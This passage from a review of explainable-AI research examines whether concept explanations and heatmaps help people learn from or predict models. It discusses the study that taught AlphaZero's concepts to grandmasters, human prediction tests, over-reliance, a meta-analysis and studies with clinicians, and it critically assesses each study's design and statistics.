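- *Novelty.* They ran positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's own games through the network, and extracted a set of basic directions from each collection. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions reconstructed its vector more accurately than the human ones did, however many directions they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

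About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both filters. Novelty is measured against a sample of human games, so a concept that grandmasters understand but rarely get to use could also pass.

### Four grandmasters, before and after

Four leading grandmasters took part, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each first attempted four puzzles per concept, for three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's best lines, and finally attempted new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers assigned puzzles to the first and last stages at random and never told the players which concept a puzzle illustrated. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

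| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

All four improved, and the overall success rate rose from 25% to 47%. Results improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, but if each concept counts as one observation, the standard error calculated from the published totals is at least 0.3, which would make the gain less certain than reported.

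The study had no control group, so it can't show what caused the improvement. The players may have learned the concepts, or they may just have become more willing to consider strange moves after seeing AlphaZero play them. The researchers acknowledge the second possibility, though they think players this experienced are less susceptible to it. The later puzzles may also have been easier by chance, since each stage had only about four per concept. A control group could have studied AlphaZero's lines for unrelated positions before taking the same final test, much as the student network did.

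One concept shows how hard it is to know what the players learned. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then moved it back to the grandmaster's square. The advanced pawn weakened Black's king, so White could later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight. Without that weakness, the sacrifice would have lost the game.

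The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using the opponent's weaknesses to pursue long-term aims, often by improving the placement of one's own pieces. They acknowledge that this description may be incomplete and that it isn't clear exactly what the concept's examples have in common. So the grandmaster may have learned AlphaZero's concept, or a looser lesson about quiet moves and sacrifices.

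### Later attempts to learn from stronger players

In their proposal for explanation through conversation, Kim and colleagues imagine combining this approach with new words. A version of AlphaZero that could talk might introduce a concept with a name such as "super_chess_37", then choose puzzles just beyond the player's ability and answer questions about them. Players in the grandmaster study could not ask AlphaZero why a different move failed.

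More recent work has tried to express chess engines' ideas in existing words. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) asked language models to explain why one move was better than another by naming a property that is present after the good move and absent after the weaker one. They then checked whether the property also separated good positions from bad ones that had not been used to find it. Some of the bad positions were near misses, in which a player followed the good plan but made a mistake later. The property "Black has a pawn on d6" failed because it was just as true of the near misses.

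A property's score on this test is its lowest accuracy across three groups of eight positions. When asked directly, Claude Fable 5 scored 3.1%. The researchers' method, BinProp, first has the model collect properties that are more common in winning positions than in losing ones, then selects those that fit the move. This raised the score to 29.6%, the highest of eight models. Tossing a coin for every position would score about 35% on average, so even the best explanations leave out much of what makes a move good.

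Fifteen titled players compared BinProp's explanations with the direct ones and preferred BinProp's in 59.9% of 232 choices, but the margin of error includes 50%. The players gave only their preferences, so the study doesn't show whether they learned anything. Press and Golubev don't claim that the properties match the engine's internal reasoning.

The QUEEN system connects a chess network directly to a language model. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) report in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* that it plays at about the level of a typical grandmaster and explains its moves in fluent English. They gave the language model new tokens for the 64 squares and 12 types of piece, partly because its embeddings for words like "bishop" and "knight" could bring in meanings from outside chess. This is a practical reason to add new words even for familiar concepts. Bhaskar and colleagues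 used other language models to judge the coherence of the explanations, which doesn't test whether people can learn from them.

Some evidence suggests that Go players have learned from machines without anyone isolating a concept for them. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites a 2023 paper that found human players had improved in response to the unusual moves of superhuman programs. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) studied professional games from 1980 to 2026 and measured how strongly the unsettled areas of a board are connected, so that a move in one affects the rest. Since 2016, professionals have kept more of these connections open, as strong programs do. But the rise began around 2008, eight years before AlphaGo's victory, and the study can't separate the influence of AI from other changes in the game.

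Two other experiments have a comparison group, which the grandmaster study lacked. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) teaches two standard chess tactics, forks and pins, and compares useful explanations with empty ones and with none. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) passes strategies for a puzzle down several generations of players. Some lines start with an AI system and others only with people, and the study compares the last generation's scores to test whether a machine's discovery lasts. Players also write down their strategies, so the researchers can check whether they can both use the counterintuitive idea and state it.

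## Whether concept explanations help people predict a model

Most tests of concept explanations examine the model, for example by erasing a concept to see whether the output changes. An explanation can pass such a test without helping people predict what the model will do. In experiments with people, concept explanations helped a great deal when a model relied on something easy to name, such as a snowy background, but little or not at all on harder tasks. Explanations can also make people more willing to accept a model's mistakes.

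### Measuring understanding

Researchers measure understanding in several ways:

- In a *prediction test*, people study some inputs together with the model's outputs and explanations, then predict its outputs for new inputs. Researchers also call this a test of *simulatability*.
- In an *error-detection test*, people judge which of the model's outputs are wrong.
- In a *planted-fault test*, researchers build a flaw into the model and people have to find it. The test in which people judged whether a black border had influenced a classifier was of this kind.

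Many studies instead ask people how clear or satisfying they find an explanation. These ratings measure plausibility, and people can be satisfied with an explanation without learning anything from it. In the black-border test, the most confident group did little better than guessing.

A prediction test can also go wrong if people still have the explanation in front of them when they predict. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, point out that an explanation that merely encoded the output would then get a perfect score. They therefore show explanations only during training and calculate

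utility = accuracy of people trained with explanations / accuracy of people trained without them

A utility of 1 means that the explanations made no difference. If people predict 78% of the outputs correctly after training with heatmaps and 60% after training without them, the utility is 1.3. The picture's correct label does not affect the score, because the task is to predict the model's output, even when it is wrong.

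### Heatmaps on three tasks

Colin and colleagues recruited 1,150 people online, of whom 723 passed the screening. Each person did one task with at most one type of explanation, in three rounds, each with five training images and seven test images. Some people saw no explanations, and others saw a placebo, a map of the parts of the image that draw people's attention, computed without using the model.

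- *Husky or wolf.* The network relied on the background, such as snow or grass. It was wrong about half of the pictures shown, so knowing the animals didn't help.
- *Leaves.* The network distinguished two plant families whose leaves have similar shapes. People with no training in botany had to work out what it used, such as the veins or the leaf's edge.
- *Foxes.* A standard image classifier often confused kit foxes with red foxes. Half of the pictures shown were ones it had got wrong.

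The table gives the average utility over the three rounds. The last three rows come from a later experiment with concept explanations.

| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Plain gradients | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
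| ACE concepts | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT concepts | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT concepts with heatmaps | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

Heatmaps were most useful for huskies and wolves. In the last round, people who had trained with Grad-CAM correctly predicted 84.1% of the model's outputs, compared with 62.9% for those without explanations. The gains on leaves were smaller, and different methods did best. Plain gradients, for example, were among the most useful heatmaps for leaves, though they had been among the least useful for huskies. On foxes, none of the heatmaps improved predictions.

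Colin and colleagues looked for the cause of this failure. They measured faithfulness by removing the highlighted pixels and recording how far the model's score fell. The heatmaps for foxes were no less faithful than the others, and on the two tasks where heatmaps helped, the least useful methods were among the most faithful by this measure. The visual complexity of the heatmaps didn't explain the failure either.

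A better predictor was how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. A heatmap can show that a fox's ears mattered, but not whether the network responded to pointed ears or round ones. Colin and colleagues conclude that heatmaps show people where to look but not what to look for. A highlighted red sports car is ambiguous for the same reason. The evidence is only suggestive, because three tasks are too few to separate the effect of visual similarity from other things that made the foxes difficult.

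### Adding concepts to the same test

Concept explanations did not help people with the foxes, which suggests that not knowing what the model saw was not the whole problem. Fel and colleagues repeated the test with ACE and their own method, CRAFT. One group saw only example crops of CRAFT's concepts for each class. Another also saw heatmaps of where each concept appeared in a picture.

On huskies and wolves, the group with both kinds of information predicted 95.5% of the outputs in the last round. Concepts alone were slightly more useful than the best heatmap, and the combination was better still. On leaves, CRAFT's lead over the best heatmap was only 0.02, which could easily be due to chance.

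On foxes, people scored lower with every type of concept explanation than with none. In the last round, people trained with CRAFT's concepts and heatmaps were right 49.4% of the time, no better than chance, compared with 58.8% for people without explanations. Colin and colleagues' account is therefore incomplete at best. Perhaps the crops for the two foxes also looked alike, so people still couldn't tell which property mattered.

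The comparison between concepts and heatmaps also has weaknesses. Fel and colleagues apparently compared new participants with those from the earlier study instead of randomly assigning people to all the conditions, since their published scores for heatmaps and for no explanation are identical to that study's. They were also testing their own method.

Results from planted-fault tests are also mixed. In the black-border test, concept relevance propagation revealed the fault more often than the best heatmaps. But Colin and colleagues describe another team's study that used artificial images, so the researchers knew exactly which attributes had biased the model. Neither concept explanations nor *counterfactual* ones, which show how an input must change to get a different output, helped people identify these attributes better than no explanation did. Concepts may have worked well for the black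 border and the snowy background because both are easy to see and name.

Results for text look stronger, but the test was easier. In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025), people inferred a model's outputs from its concept explanations. With the paper's method, they were right 98.3% of the time on beer reviews and 86.7% on news articles, compared with 83.3% and 78.3% with an older concept method. They could see the explanations while predicting, so some explanations may have revealed the answer. For example, a person could tell from "fruity" and "well balanced" that a beer review is positive without knowing how the model would treat a different review.

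### The limit of 32 concepts

The advice to use at most 32 concepts in an explanation comes from an experiment by Ramaswamy and colleagues with 125 people recruited online. Each person saw ten pictures and had to say which of four scenes, such as "bedroom", a classifier had predicted. Three groups received explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts and marked which concepts were in the picture. A program then added up the weights of the marked concepts to give each scene a score. A fourth group saw ten example pictures for each scene instead.

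| Explanation | Share of the concepts present that people recognised | Median time per picture | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example pictures | – | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

Guessing would give 25%, so people did learn something about the classifier. But the researchers had chosen only pictures for which the scene with the highest score was the classifier's prediction, so someone who marked every concept correctly would have scored 100%. People made mistakes because their view of what was in a picture differed from its labels. Concepts were also barely better than examples, which took less time.

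Extra concepts made recognition worse but left prediction almost unchanged, and nobody did the recognition task with more than 32 concepts, so the experiment doesn't show that understanding collapses beyond that number. The limit of 32 is based partly on people's stated preferences. When Ramaswamy and colleagues offered explanations with 4 to 64 concepts and showed how often each explanation correctly accounted for the classifier's predictions, 82% of people chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% chose 64. The limit is a sensible design rule for the general public, but developers looking for a fault may accept longer explanations.

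Many methods use far more concepts than this. Ramaswamy and colleagues list explanations that draw on 660 or 1,197 concepts, and the bird bottlenecks use 112. A large vocabulary may not be a problem if each explanation selects only a few concepts from it. The decoder that keeps 16 of its 32,768 concepts for each token is within the limit for a single token, but an answer based on 16 tokens could involve up to 256 concepts. People also have to recognise the selected concepts, and an automatic label such as "Luis" may not help them.

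### Confidence in wrong predictions

People often use explanations to decide whether to accept a particular output. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2022) tested this with nearly 1,000 people, using two kinds of heatmap and two kinds of prototype explanation. Prototype explanations match parts of a picture to parts of training pictures. The study hid the class names so that people had to rely on the explanations.

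When people saw one prediction at a time, they found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. In a harder test, they saw four predictions for the same picture, each with its explanation, and picked the correct one only about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. People also disagreed with the prototype models about which parts of pictures were similar.

The researchers had greatly simplified the prototype explanations. One model's decision tree has 511 branching points, which overwhelmed people in pilot studies, so participants completed only the last two steps. The full explanations would probably have been even harder to use. Participants would still give up explanations only for a model that was 6.2% to 10.9% more accurate.

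An explanation that increases trust can improve decisions without improving understanding. Suppose the bank's model is right about 80 of 100 loan applications and a loan officer working alone is right about 70. If an explanation just persuades the officer to accept every recommendation, the officer will be right about 80 too. But the officer has learned nothing about the model and now accepts all 20 of its mistakes, which is known as *over-reliance*.

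Plain-language conversation doesn't remove the problem. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) tested an assistant that answers questions about a model's explanations. People who trusted the system more, or found its explanations more useful, were less likely to reject good advice but more likely to accept bad advice. These tendencies cancelled out, so neither trust nor perceived usefulness was correlated with better decisions. People who scored higher on a test of which features mattered to the model did make better decisions. These correlations suggest that understanding a model improves people's decisions and that merely feeling informed doesn't, though more careful participants might simply have done better on both the test and the decisions.

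### How much explanations add to an AI's advice

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combines the results of 27 articles on classification tasks. It measures each effect as a *standardised mean difference*, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the spread of individual scores.

People performed 0.52 standard deviations better with an AI's predictions and explanations than when working alone. Most of this improvement came from the predictions. Adding explanations to the predictions improved performance by only 0.09 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16), or about 0.9 percentage points if individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points.

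Even this may be too high, because gains were larger in studies at high risk of bias. The added effect was 0.28 in those studies and 0.05 in studies at low risk, where it wasn't statistically significant.

| Explanation | Added effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for input variables | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Examples | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactuals | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

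Only the first of these differs significantly from zero, but the three don't differ significantly from one another, so the table doesn't show that scores for input variables work best. Haag's analysis has no category for concept explanations. It also measures how well people did the task rather than how well they understood the model, which is what a prediction test measures. People could understand the model better and still make only slightly better decisions, particularly if they had little opportunity to use what they had learned.

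### Studies with doctors

Experts might get more from concept explanations because they already know the relevant vocabulary. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies with 861 clinicians. Heatmaps and other input attributions appeared in 37 studies, examples in 11 and concepts in only 6. The median study had ten clinicians, and the reviewers rated about 60% of the studies at high risk of bias.

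Of the 33 studies that measured trust directly, 24 found that explanations increased it, and 23 of 34 found better clinical decisions. But some of these gains came from the AI's predictions rather than the explanations. In one study that the review counts as positive, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also had a heatmap, and the last increase wasn't statistically significant. In an emergency department, 45 physicians received predictions and heatmaps during real work and didn't change their diagnoses, even though the model was accurate.

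A study of 27 ophthalmologists also found that what they thought they had understood often differed from what they had actually understood.

Only six studies directly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from an AI's mistakes. Two found that they did, and both used explanations designed to prompt doubt, for example by presenting contrasting arguments. Two others found harm. In one, clinicians followed the AI in 86% of cases even when the researchers had deliberately chosen wrong outputs. In the other, with 28 clinicians diagnosing breast cancer, more detailed explanations reduced accuracy without changing trust, so confusion is a more likely cause than excessive trust. Over-reliance also occurs outside imaging, since 10 of the 57 studies in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026) described it or related biases.

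In their review, Ud Din and colleagues suggest that concepts and examples may improve decisions more consistently than heatmaps do. This is plausible, but six studies of concepts are too few to establish it, and some measured only opinions. In the largest concept trial they describe, 46 clinicians at six hospitals used a system for pregnancy ultrasound scans. The clinicians found its explanations of image regions useful in 72.4% of cases, but this doesn't show that they could predict what the system would do or catch its errors.

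### Comparisons still missing

Research on concepts has grown much faster than research on whether people can use them. In a position paper on the foundations of explainability, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) analysed 617 papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. About 31% concerned concept explanations, but only 11% of all the papers included a user study. The researchers used a language model to do the counting, and its answers matched their own in 88% of a small sample. The analysis did not cover human-computer interaction conferences, where user studies are more common.

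In *ConEx* (2026), 58 people matched a highlighted concept to one of five candidates and described the concepts in a word or two. This tests whether people recognise a concept and agree on its name, which they need to do before they can use it to predict a model. *ConSim* (2025) tests whether concept explanations help with prediction, but uses language models in place of people. This makes large comparisons easier, but a language model may get information from a word that means something else to a person, as with "lack", which shortened Gemma's answers.

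None of the experiments described here compares concepts, heatmaps, examples and plain-language descriptions of the same model in a single randomised prediction test. Such a test would need to hide the explanations when people make their predictions, include enough of the model's mistakes to reveal over-reliance, and involve both experts and members of the public. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) took a useful step by measuring trust, reliance and performance separately as sonographers estimated the age of a fetus with prototype explanations, but only ten sonographers took part.

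The gap is widest for the newest methods. The tests of verbalizers described earlier used AI agents as auditors or checked the descriptions against the text, and the study that taught AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters had no control group. A good experiment on verbalizers would give one group the correct description of an activation and another group the description of an activation from an unrelated input. If the second group predicted the model's behavior as well as the first, any benefit would have come from reading fluent text.
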